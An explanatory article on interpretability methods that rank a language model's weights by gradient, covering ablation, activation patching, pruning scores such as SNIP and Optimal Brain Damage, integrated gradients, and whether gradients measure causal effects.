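# Ranking a Language Model's Weights by Gradient: What It Explains Causally and Where It Fails

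## Weights, gradients and interventions in a language model

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Models of the same design differ mostly in their weights (also called parameters), the numbers that training adjusts, often billions of them. The gradient of an output with respect to a weight is the rate at which the output changes as that weight changes and the others stay fixed. Software can compute this rate for every weight at once, so researchers use it to rank weights, and larger parts of the model, by how much they seem to matter for some behaviour, such as recalling a fact or filling in "he" rather than "she" after the word "physician". Researchers disagree about whether a high rank shows that a weight causes the behaviour.

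### From a prompt to a score for every next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a teaching tool for lay users, reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token, and each layer in a stack then adds to that vector. The running total at each token's position is called the residual stream.

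Each layer adds to the stream twice. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out the arithmetic of both additions. The first comes from the attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to the current one. Each head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much each earlier position contributes, and the value and output matrices determine what the head copies from there into the stream. Researchers call the shares that a head assigns to earlier positions "attention weights", but these are not weights in the sense used here, because the model computes them afresh for every prompt.

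The second addition comes from the feed-forward layer, which treats each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each number that comes out of the non-linear function is the activation of one neuron. A neuron, then, is one hidden unit of the feed-forward layer, together with the weights that feed it (a column of the first matrix) and the weights that read it (a row of the second). If n₁, n₂ and so on are the activations and v₁, v₂ and so on the outgoing rows, the layer adds

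n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + n₃v₃ + …

to the stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream at the final position into one score, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

GPT-2 small, an old model that interpretability researchers still use often, has about 124 million weights. Roughly 57 million are in the feed-forward layers, 28 million in the 144 attention heads and 39 million in the table of token vectors. The feed-forward layers contain 36,864 neurons, each with 768 incoming and 768 outgoing weights. "Component" here means one of the larger parts of the model, such as an attention head or a whole feed-forward layer.

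### The behaviour measure

A gradient needs a single number to differentiate, and a model puts out tens of thousands of logits. The researcher therefore has to pick one number to stand for the behaviour. Take the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" and the behaviour measure

m = logit("Paris") − logit("Rome").

Suppose the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" are 11 and 15. Then m is 11 − 15 = −4, and softmax makes "Rome" about 55 times as probable as "Paris". Any change that pushes the model towards "Paris", the wrong city, raises m.

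Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust a difference of logits more than the other common measures, such as the probability of "Paris". A component that favours city names in general raises both logits, so its effect cancels in the difference. Components also add to logits more or less directly, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. However, a change that merely damages the model tends to even out all its answers, which moves m from −4 towards zero and looks like progress towards "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately. For behaviour that takes more than a word, researchers often differentiate the loss instead, which is high when the model assigns low probability to a given text. Changing the measure changes the gradients,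 and so possibly the ranking.

### Three gradients that are easy to confuse

For a weight w, the gradient ∂m/∂w predicts what a small change will do:

change in m ≈ (∂m/∂w) × (change in w).

This prediction is the first-order estimate. With a gradient of 0.6, raising the weight by 0.01 should raise m by about 0.006. The estimate assumes that m changes linearly with the weight near its current value, which is safe for a change of 0.01 but much less safe for deleting the weight.

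One can also compute the gradient with respect to an input token's vector. This shows which words of the prompt the output is sensitive to, for example whether it is sensitive to "Colosseum", but not which parts of the model produce the output. A third option is the gradient with respect to an activation, a value that exists only while the model processes a particular prompt.

A neuron's activation can have a large gradient on a prompt where its outgoing weights have none. If the activation is exactly zero on the Colosseum prompt, slightly changing the outgoing weights has no effect, so their gradients are zero. The gradient with respect to the activation can still be large, because turning the neuron on would add its outgoing weights, scaled by the activation, to the residual stream. The neuron would then rank high by its activation gradient while its outgoing weights ranked at the bottom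 by theirs, even with the same prompt and the same m. On another prompt where the neuron is active, the same unchanged weights can have large gradients, because a weight's gradient depends on the prompt and the behaviour measure as well as the model.

### Why gradients are cheap

The obvious way to measure how much each weight matters is to change the weights one at a time and rerun the model. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yu. E. Nesterov's work, explains that estimating a gradient this way takes n + 1 evaluations for n inputs and gives an inexact result, because rounding error dominates when the change is too small and the linear approximation fails when it is too large. Ablating weights one at a time, which means setting each to zero, also takes one forward pass (a complete run of the model) per weight. At a hundred passes a second, this would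 take two weeks for a single prompt on GPT-2 small, and two and a half years on a model with eight billion weights, even if that model ran just as fast.

Backpropagation avoids all this by working backward from the output. The forward pass stores the intermediate values. The backward pass then starts at m and moves down through the layers, using the chain rule to calculate how sensitive m is to each intermediate value. At each layer, it reuses the results from the layers above. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) gives the example y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂) at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5, where one backward sweep yields both derivatives, 5.5 and about 1.72. A function with a billion inputs would still need only one sweep. According to the survey, computing a full gradient typically takes two to three times as much computation as the function itself, and always less than six times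 as much. In the survey's timing test on a 50-variable function from thermodynamics, the backward method took about twice as long as the function, while nudging the variables took about 29 times as long. The backward method needs more memory, however, because it has to store the intermediate values. Training uses the same procedure, so any software that can train a model can also produce these gradients.

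The computation that gradients save matters most when researchers test single weights. Ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in turn takes 144 forward passes, which run in seconds, so there is no need for a gradient approximation. The number of passes grows quickly when researchers test every component at every token position over thousands of prompts, or every connection between components. Ferrando and colleagues call one forward pass per tested element impractical for large models, and they point to gradient approximations that score every connection with two forward passes and one backward pass.

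### Ablation and activation patching

A gradient predicts how a tiny change would affect m, while an intervention means making a change, usually a large one, and measuring its effect on m.

Ablation sets a weight, a neuron or a component to zero, or to its average value over many texts. The average is often better for activations, because zero has no special meaning there and may put the model in a state that no ordinary prompt produces. Ablating activations also removes all the information they carry. For "The Colosseum is in", this includes the identity of the building, the fact that the sentence is in English, and the fact that it concerns a location.

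Activation patching replaces an internal value with the value from a different prompt. It takes three runs. In Lincroft and colleagues' example, the model first processes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, and its activations are saved. In the second run, it processes "The Colosseum is in the city of" and outputs "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but swaps in the saved layer-20 activation from the token "Tower", and the model outputs "Paris". When the researchers decoded that activation into words, "France" came first and "Paris" third, so decoding alone would not have shown how the later layers would use it.

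The choice of the other prompt determines what a patch can find. Heimersheim and Nanda list several options for the Colosseum sentence: swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" isolates the landmark, an Italian translation isolates the language, and asking for the country rather than the city isolates which attribute the model retrieves. Patching cannot detect parts that behave identically on both prompts, even if the answer depends heavily on them. It also replaces activations, not weights, so a successful patch on a neuron is evidence about that neuron on that pair of prompts, but does not show which of its 1,536 weights matter.

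### Sensitivity, necessity and sufficiency

"This part causes the behaviour" can mean at least three things: a small change to the part would change the output (sensitivity), the behaviour fails without the part (necessity), or the part can produce the behaviour by itself in a run that otherwise lacks it (sufficiency). The gradient measures sensitivity. To test necessity, researchers ablate the part, or patch in a value from a run without the behaviour, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising. To test sufficiency, they patch a value from a run with the behaviour into a run without it, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. They warn that noising and denoising are not symmetric.

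Two toy circuits show how much the answers can differ. In both, parts A and B each have the value 1 when the behaviour is present and 0 when it is absent. The first circuit outputs A × B, which is 1 only if both parts are 1. The second outputs A + B, capped at 1, so the output is 1 if either part is 1.

| Question about part A | Output = A × B | Output = A + B, capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: does a small change in A, from A = B = 1, move the output? | Yes, gradient 1 | No, gradient 0 |
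| Necessary: does the output fall if A becomes 0? | Yes, from 1 to 0 | No, it stays at 1 |
| Sufficient: starting from A = B = 0, does restoring A restore the output? | No, it stays at 0 | Yes, from 0 to 1 |

In both circuits, the gradient agrees with the test of necessity and disagrees with the test of sufficiency. The agreement depends on the example's starting values. If the second circuit instead starts at A = 1 and B = 0.5, a small change in A still does nothing, but removing A halves the output.

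Heimersheim and Nanda give an invented example closer to language. A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that detects the two together raises the logit of "Prize". Breaking either part breaks the prediction. Restoring only the neuron's output repairs it, but restoring only the head's output does not, because the word "Peace" is still missing. Someone who ran only restoration tests would conclude that the head plays no part. *Causal Localization*, a Northeastern University course page, makes the same distinction between tests. Replacing an activation with noise or zeros tests whether a component is necessary, and replacing it with the value from another meaningful prompt tests whether it is sufficient.

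### Two test cases: knowledge conflict and bias

A knowledge conflict is a clash between two sources for the same answer. In a conflict of context against memory, the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training: "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The logit of "London" minus the logit of "Warsaw" is a ready-made behaviour measure. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran such prompts on 31 models and found that rewording the question alone could shift the share of memorised answers by as much as 95 percentage points. They also checked that the models knew the facts in the first place, since a small model that never learned a book's author has no memory for the prompt to contradict. The order of events matters as well. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6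 followed a false statement 99.1% of the time when it simply preceded the question, and 85.1% of the time when the model had already given its own answer. In a conflict of memory against memory, both answers come from training. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, produced such conflicts on purpose by training models on invented biographies in which, for example, the same person attends two different universities. (Two passages in one prompt can also contradict each other, a third kind that has less to do with stored knowledge.)

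The second test case is bias, where stereotyped predictions are hard to separate from factually gendered ones. A prediction is factually gendered when the text or the meaning of a word determines the gender, as with "he" for a king or "she" for an actress. It is stereotyped when it rests only on an association in the training text, as when a model continues a sentence about an unnamed physician with "he". *Causality for Large Language Models* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a stereotype overriding the meaning of a sentence. Asked who "he" is in "The physician hired the secretary because he is highly recommended", LLaMa3 answered that it was the physician, although a recommendation is a reason to hire the secretary. One natural measure of the behaviour, the logit of "he" minus the logit of "she", is high for both the king and the physician. Gradients of this measure on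 physician sentences alone cannot show whether the top-ranked weights carry the stereotype or the ordinary grammar of gender, so a study needs both stereotyped and factually gendered prompts.

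## How gradients are turned into a ranking of weights

Most studies follow roughly the same procedure. The researcher chooses prompts and a behaviour measure, runs backpropagation, and converts each weight's gradient into a score. Each prompt yields its own scores, so the researcher combines them across prompts, and often also adds up the scores within a row, a neuron or a head. Finally, a threshold separates the weights that count as important from the rest. The choices made at each step can reverse the ranking.

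### Prompts and measure

Researchers have scored weights using anything from a hundred examples to half a million tokens. *As easy as PIE* (Tropeano, Ruotsalo et al., 2025) scored the weights of BERT, an older language model, on 100 random training examples. *SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) scored image classifiers on a single batch of 100 or 128 images. *Deep Language Geometry* (Shamrai and Hamolia, 2025) sampled 524,288 tokens per language from each text collection to find which weights matter for each of 106 languages.

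The number of prompts probably matters less than what they have in common. If every prompt asks for the city of a landmark, then weights that handle English grammar, weights that favour city names and weights that store information about the Colosseum can all score highly. A second set of prompts helps separate them. Studies of bias contrast the gradients from paired prompts, and some studies of knowledge conflict use one set of prompts to score weights for pruning and another to score weights for preservation.

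How important a network's weights appear depends on how its error is measured. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, an early paper on deleting weights, Le Cun, Denker and Solla removed a whole layer from a network that read handwritten digits, which halved its number of weights. The squared error grew tenfold on the training digits and by 50% on the test digits, but the network misclassified fewer test digits than before.

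### The estimate for removing one weight

Write g for the gradient ∂m/∂w. Ablating the weight takes it from w to 0, a change of −w, so the first-order estimate is

change in m ≈ −w × g.

A model with three weights is enough to show how this differs from ranking by the gradient itself. Let the output be

y = w₁x₁ + w₂w₃x₂,

with inputs x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 1, and weights w₁ = 0.1, w₂ = 2 and w₃ = 1.5. The output is 1 + 3 = 4.

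| Weight | Value | Gradient | Weight × gradient | Measured fall in y after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| w₂ | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| w₃ | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

w₁ has by far the largest gradient because its input is large. But w₁ is only 0.1, so the product of weight and gradient ranks it last. Removing the weights one at a time confirms this order, which makes the product the right measure of what the model loses without a weight. The gradient alone is still useful for finding the weight where a small edit would change y most. For example, adding 0.1 to w₁ raises y by 1, while adding 0.1 to w₂ raises it by only 0.15.

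The products match the measured effects exactly here because y is linear in each weight separately. But adding the products for w₂ and w₃ gives 6, which overstates the effect of removing both, since that lowers y by only 3. The two weights form a chain, so once one is removed, removing the other has no further effect.

### Rescaling a weight and its neighbour

If we multiply w₂ by 10 and divide w₃ by 10, they become 20 and 0.15. Their product is still 3, so the model gives the same output for every input. But the gradient of w₂ falls from 1.5 to 0.15, and the gradient of w₃ rises from 2 to 20. Ranked by gradient, w₃ moves from second place to first, ahead of w₁, while w₂ stays last. Multiplying each weight by its gradient still gives 3 for both w₂ (20 × 0.15) and w₃ (0.15 × 20).

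Whenever a weight grows by a factor c and a neighbouring weight shrinks to compensate, the gradient of the first weight shrinks by the same factor, so the product of the weight and its gradient stays the same.

Transformers contain many such pairs. An attention head's value and output matrices are multiplied together, so doubling the first and halving the second doesn't change any prediction. The same is true of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights (with any bias scaled too) if its non-linear function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Two models that behave identically on every prompt can therefore have very different rankings by raw gradient, so the raw gradient is a poor basis for claims about what a model depends on. Ranking by magnitude, with the largest weights first, has the same problem.

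### When the sign matters

Lee and colleagues derived the product slightly differently. They multiplied each weight by a switch c, with c = 1 for present and c = 0 for removed, to measure how the loss L changes when each switch flips. Flipping the switches one at a time takes a forward pass per weight, so they let c vary continuously and took the derivative at c = 1. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) shows that this derivative equals w × ∂L/∂w. The SNIP score is its absolute value divided by the sum of the absolute values for all weights, which puts the scores on a common scale without changing their order.

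They dropped the sign because they pruned networks before training, when a connection that currently raises the loss is as useful as one that lowers it, since training can still change the weight. In a trained model, most causal claims depend on the sign. Take m = logit("Paris") − logit("Rome") on the Colosseum prompt. A weight whose product is +0.5 currently pushes m towards "Paris" by an estimated 0.5, and one whose product is −0.5 pushes it towards "Rome" by the same estimated amount. An absolute score ranks them equally, so ablating the top-ranked weights would remove both kinds, and their effects on m would partly cancel.

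Anyone who claims that certain weights produce an answer should keep the sign of each weight's score. The absolute value suits compression, which aims to preserve every weight whose removal would disturb the model in either direction.

### Combining prompts, and why averages vanish

The ranking also depends on whether signs are removed before or after averaging over prompts. Suppose weight A has a product of +6 on half the prompts and −6 on the other half, while weight B has +1 on all of them. Averaging the signed products gives 0 for A and 1 for B, so B ranks higher. Averaging the absolute values gives 6 and 1, so A ranks higher, and averaging the squares gives 36 and 1. The signed average describes a weight's effect on the whole set of prompts, while the other two describe how much it matters on a typical prompt. Papers do not always make clear which they used. SNIP takes the absolute value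 after averaging, because Lee and colleagues differentiated the loss of a whole batch.

With the training loss, the estimates should cancel almost completely when averaged over the training data. Training moves each weight against the average gradient of the loss, and at a minimum of the loss that average is zero for every weight. The average of the estimate −w × g is therefore zero too, even for weights the model cannot work without. Le Cun and colleagues base their method on this fact.

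Language models rarely reach an exact minimum, so their average gradients are small but not zero. These remaining gradients are not very informative, because part of them is noise and part may come from weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. If training converges under such a penalty, the remaining gradient of each weight is proportional to the weight, with the opposite sign. The score −w × g is then proportional to w², so ranking weights by this score is the same as ranking them by magnitude.

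Researchers can still use gradients on selected prompts. Training pushes the average gradient of the loss over the whole corpus toward zero, but the gradients on ten sentences about landmarks need not cancel. The gradient of a difference between two logits need not average to zero either, because that difference is not the training loss.

### Squared gradients and second derivatives

Squaring each prompt's gradient before averaging prevents cancellation. The usual name for the result is a Fisher score, after Fisher information, a statistical measure of how much a probability distribution shifts when one of its parameters moves. For a weight w it is

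F = average of (∂ log p / ∂w)²,

where p is the probability that the model assigns to a text. Strictly, the average runs over texts sampled from the model itself, but many researchers substitute real texts because they already have them. A high F means that a small nudge changes the model's predictions, without saying in which direction. Since F contains no factor of w, it has the same trouble with rescaling as the raw gradient, and multiplying by w² repairs it.

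Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, compared a score of this repaired kind with actual ablation. They trained small networks, with three hidden layers of 300 units, to compute five arithmetic rules at once. They scored each weight both by silencing it and measuring the change in the output, and by estimating the squared first-order change that its removal would cause. With either score, keeping the top weights for one rule preserved that rule and impaired the others. This is encouraging for the gradient estimate, but sets of top weights could behave similarly even if the two methods ranked individual weights differently. The networks are also much smaller than a language model.

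Optimal Brain Damage uses second derivatives instead. It starts from the Taylor expansion of the loss, which adds corrections to the first-order estimate. If each weight i changes by dᵢ, then

change in L = Σ gᵢdᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢdᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼdᵢdⱼ + higher terms,

where the third sum runs over pairs of different weights. Here hᵢᵢ is the second derivative with respect to weight i, a measure of how sharply the loss curves around the weight's present value, and hᵢⱼ measures how changing one weight alters the gradient of another. Le Cun and colleagues make three assumptions to simplify this. Training has converged, so the first sum is zero. The weights do not interact, so the third sum is zero. The loss is close to quadratic, so the higher terms are negligible. Setting dᵢ = −wᵢ for a removed weight leaves the score

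s = ½ × h × w².

Le Cun and colleagues tested the method on a digit-reading network with 2,578 adjustable weights, trained on about 9,300 examples. The interactions would have required a table of some 6.5 million numbers, whereas the diagonal terms h take about as much computation as a gradient. Deleting the lowest-scoring weights raised the loss far less than deleting the smallest ones. The sum of the scores also predicted the rise in loss well for the first 800 or so deletions, about 30% of the weights, but then diverged from the measured rise. Le Cun and colleagues attribute this to the interactions, which matter more as more weights are deleted, and to the higher-order terms, which matter more for larger weights. In the three-weight model, the interaction term accounts for the entire difference between the predicted rise of 6 and the measured rise of 3.

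They also mention the Levenberg–Marquardt approximation, which replaces the second derivative with squared first derivatives, so the estimate is never negative. Their score is then close to a Fisher score multiplied by w².

*Second order derivatives for network pruning* introduced a successor called Optimal Brain Surgeon, which drops the assumption that weights do not interact. The paper also states that pruning by magnitude often deletes small weights that the network needs. Optimal Brain Surgeon scores a weight w as w² / (2 × [H⁻¹]), where H is the full table of second derivatives and [H⁻¹] is the entry for that weight in its inverse. Inverting H for a whole language model is infeasible, so current methods work on one layer at a time. Shamrai and Hamolia use a version in which the "loss" is the change in the layer's own output. This makes the calculation feasible, but it no longer takes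 the model's final answer into account. A weight could score highly because it changes the layer's output a great deal, even if that change has no effect on later layers.

Lee and colleagues object that magnitude and second-order scores both depend on the scale of the weights. They are right about magnitude, but the exchange between neighbours described above leaves second-order scores unchanged, because if w grows by a factor of c, h shrinks by a factor of c² and h × w² stays the same. Optimal Brain Damage does still need a trained network.

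| Score | Formula | What it estimates | Keeps the sign? | Survives rescaling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gradient | abs(g) | Effect of the same small nudge to every weight | No | No |
| First-order estimate | −w × g | Change from removing the weight, if the measure is linear in it | Yes | Yes |
| SNIP | abs(w × g) | Size of that change | No | Yes |
| Fisher | average of g² | Shift in the model's probabilities after a small nudge | No | No |
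| Optimal Brain Damage | ½ × h × w² | Rise in loss from removing the weight, at a minimum | No, it predicts only rises | Yes |

### From weights to rows, neurons and heads

A list of a billion individual weights is hard to interpret, so researchers usually add up scores over larger groups. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) groups weights into rows, each containing the weights into or out of one neuron in the feed-forward layers. The simplest group score is the sum of each weight times its gradient, w × g. The negative of that sum is a first-order estimate of the effect of removing the whole group.

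The scores of a neuron's outgoing weights add up to the neuron's activation times the gradient with respect to that activation, summed over token positions. Minus this total is the first-order estimate of the effect of ablating the neuron. If the neuron uses ReLU, the scores of its incoming weights and bias add up to the same number. Adding up the scores of all the neuron's weights therefore counts its contribution twice, for the same reason that the scores of w₂ and w₃ added up to 6. Summing only the scores of the outgoing weights avoids this.

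In an attention head, one can also mix the internal dimensions of the value matrix and undo the mixing in the output matrix without changing any prediction. This changes the product of weight and gradient for individual weights, but not the sum of those products over each matrix. The sum for a whole head is therefore better defined than the score of any one weight inside it.

Group size can also distort a comparison. A head in GPT-2 small has 196,608 weights, 128 times as many as a neuron, so a sum of absolute scores will favour heads almost regardless of what they do. Averaging removes this advantage but lowers the score of a group in which only a few weights matter. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) found in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* that the average signed score was close to zero in every layer of the three models they examined, because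 positive and negative scores cancelled out. To compare layers, they ranked all the weights in the model and averaged the ranks within each layer, which prevents a few huge scores from dominating the result.

### Where to cut

The last step is to keep the highest-ranked weights. Lee and colleagues fix the number of weights to retain and apply one cutoff to the whole network. Shamrai and Hamolia regard their scores as comparable only within a layer, so they mark the top half of each layer separately. Shi and colleagues set the cutoff at the 75th percentile of each weight matrix. A cutoff per layer or per matrix marks a fixed share of every layer as "important", so the result cannot show which layers matter most.

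The size of the selected set often reflects only the choice of threshold. In Shi and colleagues' networks without a sparsity penalty, the selected weights made up about a quarter of the total, which follows almost directly from the 75th-percentile cutoff. A claim such as "the behaviour depends on 1% of the weights" needs an ablation showing that removing those weights destroys the behaviour or that keeping only those weights preserves it.

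Weights below the cutoff can still matter for some inputs, even when removing them barely changes average accuracy. Tropeano and colleagues pruned BERT in rounds, removing the weights with the lowest product of weight and accumulated gradient and retraining after each round. With half the weights removed, average accuracy had dropped only slightly. On film reviews, however, the majority prediction of 30 pruned models differed from that of 30 unpruned models for 10% of the texts. Across their datasets, the texts on which pruned and unpruned models disagreed tended to be longer and harder to read.

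### Half a weight per million

Datta and colleagues recently used a weight-adjusted gradient, −w × ∂L/∂w, which is the first-order estimate with the loss as the measure. They acknowledge that pruning papers have long used this quantity, and they interpret it as minus the gradient of the loss with respect to the logarithm of the weight's size. It therefore measures sensitivity to percentage changes in the weight, so increasing a weight's size by 1% changes the loss by about −0.01 times this quantity.

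They trained three models, LLaMA3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B, on programming, mathematics and common-sense tasks. Then they ranked all the weights in the attention and feed-forward matrices and set those at one end of the ranking to zero. On LLaMA3.2-3B, the smallest model, zeroing about 1,500 weights (0.5 per million) brought accuracy close to zero on most of the tests. Zeroing the same number of weights chosen by gradient alone or by magnitude alone did much less harm. The experiments on all three models zeroed up to 2 weights per million. Most of the selected weights were in the last layers.

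This is good evidence that the product finds weights that its two factors miss on their own, but weaker evidence that the score estimates the effect of removing a weight. A large positive score predicts that zeroing the weight will raise the loss, and a large negative score predicts that zeroing it will lower the loss. Datta and colleagues zeroed weights from both ends of the ranking, and the model collapsed in both cases. The first-order estimate seems to have got the direction wrong for the weights at the negative end, although the paper reports accuracy rather than loss.

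The damage also went well beyond the task. Asked how much each child gets when Greg and his three siblings split $20, Qwen3-4B with 8,000 weights zeroed by absolute score repeated the name "Greg" over and over. A model in that state has lost the ability to write, so the selected weights can hardly be specific to arithmetic. (The version with the most negative scores zeroed stayed fluent on this problem but left Greg out and divided by three.)

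It is also unclear how many of the 1,500 weights are needed for the collapse. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues report that removing a single weight can destroy a model's ability to generate text and reduce its accuracy to the level of guessing. They locate such weights without any data. If the 1,500 include such a weight, it could account for much of the effect. Datta and colleagues cannot rule this out because they compare the masking results only with magnitude and gradient.

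### Integrated gradients

All the scores so far use derivatives at the model's present state. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a path instead, which helps when the measure has levelled off at the present value (saturation) even though it rose steeply on the way there. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced the method for inputs. One chooses a baseline x′, such as a black image or a vector of zeros in place of a word, and moves in a straight line from there to the actual input x. In the notation of *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the score of input i is

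IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The integral is the average gradient over the path as α goes from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the input). In practice, one averages the gradient at a number of points, so 20 points require 20 backward passes. For a differentiable f, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. The scores also do not depend on units. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal* (2022) gives the example of a model built for Fahrenheit and converted to Celsius, where the same two temperatures receive the same scores in both versions.

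For a weight, the natural baseline is zero. Shrinking all the weights together gives

IGᵢ = wᵢ × average of ∂m/∂wᵢ over models with weights αw.

In the three-weight model, the gradient of w₁ is 10 all along the path, so its score is 0.1 × 10 = 1. The gradient of w₂ is 1.5α, which averages 0.75, so its score is 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. The score of w₃ is also 1.5. The three scores sum to 4, the whole output, whereas the plain products of weight and gradient sum to 7. Integrated gradients split the joint contribution of w₂ and w₃ between them, so their scores sum to 3, which is how much the output falls when both are removed. Removing either one alone also lowers the output by 3, but its score is only 1.5.

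Shrinking only one weight to zero while holding the others fixed would make the integral exactly equal the measured effect of removing that weight. But every weight would need its own path, and ablating each weight directly would take less compute.

A baseline of zero has another drawback in a real model: the path passes through models that were never trained, and their gradients may have little to do with the finished one. If two versions of a model exist, such as those before and after a round of training, one can serve as the baseline instead. Arora and colleagues describe such a path, θ_b + α(θ_s − θ_b), between the weights θ_b and θ_s of two checkpoints. Integrated gradients along this path divide the change in behaviour between the two versions among the weights. They no longer measure how much the behaviour depends on each weight, so a weight that training left unchanged scores zero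 even if it is essential.

For activations, the baseline can come from another prompt, as in activation patching. Let a be a neuron's activation on the Colosseum prompt and a′ its activation on the Eiffel Tower prompt. The first-order score is (a − a′) × ∂m/∂a, which estimates how much patching in a′ would lower m. Arora and colleagues use an integrated version, which multiplies the same difference by the average gradient over inputs between the two prompts.

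*How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) defines a more exact variant, conductance. At each step along the path, it multiplies the gradient by the neuron's change over that step, then sums the results. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) proves that this equals integrated gradients along the curved path that the neurons follow. Conductance agrees with the less exact variant if the activation changes at a constant rate, but only conductance guarantees that a hidden layer's scores add up to the full change in output. That guarantee assumes that all information passes through the layer. In a transformer, the residual stream carries much of it around the feed-forward neurons, so their scores can add up to far less than the full change, or to more.

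## Does a gradient measure causation or only correlation?

Several papers deny that gradients reveal causes. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, accept that a gradient shows how much the output would change if someone perturbed an input, but say that gradients "do not capture the causal influence" of that input. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, similarly criticizes gradient scores for neurons. Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, list feature importance scores among the methods that find only correlated features, and Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalPrune*, explicitly make the same criticism of gradients.

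*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of ways to find and change the parts of a model behind a behaviour, separates correlation from causation differently. According to the survey, rankings by magnitude show only correlation, while gradients quickly approximate causal effects. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) scores neurons by gradient for the same reason.

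Pieced together, the case against gradients runs as follows:

1. Gradient scores come from watching a model process ordinary text, without experimenting on it.
2. Scores that come from watching reflect correlations, some of which are due to a common cause.
3. A correlation due to a common cause is not a causal effect.
4. A high gradient score therefore does not show that a weight causes the behaviour.

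The third premise is plainly true. Zhao and colleagues illustrate it with hot weather, which increases both ice cream sales and sunburns, although ice cream does not cause sunburn.

The same thing can happen inside a model, with the prompt in the role of the weather. Suppose neurons E and Z always have the same activation, but E's outgoing weights are all zero, so only Z affects the behaviour measure, m = 2Z. Across prompts, both neurons correlate perfectly with m, so a researcher who only recorded activations and outputs could not tell them apart. But the gradient of m is 2 with respect to Z and 0 with respect to E.

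The second premise holds for scores that really are correlational. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) describes one for single dimensions of an attention head's output, which the paper calls neurons. The researchers sort each neuron's activations into eight bins and calculate how much knowing the bin reduces uncertainty about the type of prompt. The formula doesn't include the model's output, so this ranking can disagree with one based on ablation. Neuron E could score very high on such a measure.

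Correlational scores can still be useful. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann (2024) found that observational tools could predict how small transformers would behave on unfamiliar inputs in a parenthesis-balancing task, and disputed that intervention is the only basis for explaining a model. But a weight can't be correlated with anything across prompts the way a neuron's activation can, because a finished model's weights have the same values on every prompt.

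The first premise is false. Backpropagation uses the model's own equations to calculate how m would change if the weight were slightly different, rather than looking for patterns in pairs of observed values.

### The derivative as a small intervention

In causal inference, do(X = x) means setting X to x regardless of what normally determines X. Forcing people to buy ice cream is do(sales = high), and it would not change the number of sunburns, even though days with high sales have more sunburns. Predicting the effect of an intervention requires a structural causal model, which lists the variables and gives a function for calculating each from its causes. Economists and doctors usually have to guess these functions, but researchers studying a neural network already have them, because they make up the network's program. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call it trivial to read a network as a structural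 causal model.

Fix a prompt and let w₀ be the present value of a weight. Then

∂m/∂w = limit, as ε → 0, of [m(do(w = w₀ + ε)) − m(do(w = w₀))] / ε,

with all the other weights held fixed. Both terms in the brackets are results of interventions, so the derivative is the effect, per unit, of a very small intervention on one weight. There is no hidden common cause to worry about, since m depends on nothing except the prompt and the weights. (The limit has to exist, which it does except at isolated kinks in functions such as ReLU.) The derivative also covers every route from the weight to the output, because the chain rule adds up the changes in all the later activations. In causal terms it is a total effect.

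Chattopadhyay and colleagues give nearly the same formula for inputs. They define an individual causal effect as the output with one input set to a chosen value, minus the output without that change, and derive the partial derivative from it. Their derivation assumes that the inputs do not cause one another. The weights of a fully trained model meet this assumption because no weight sets the value of another.

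One reason they deny that gradients are causal is that a gradient can be zero in a flat region even when the input matters, which concerns the size of the intervention. Another is that one input's score depends on the values of the others. Their example is y = ab, with a baseline of a = b = 2. Integrated gradients score a at about 3.5 when a = 3 and b = 5, but at about 51 when a = 3 and b = 100. They call this misleading because a and its baseline are the same in both cases.

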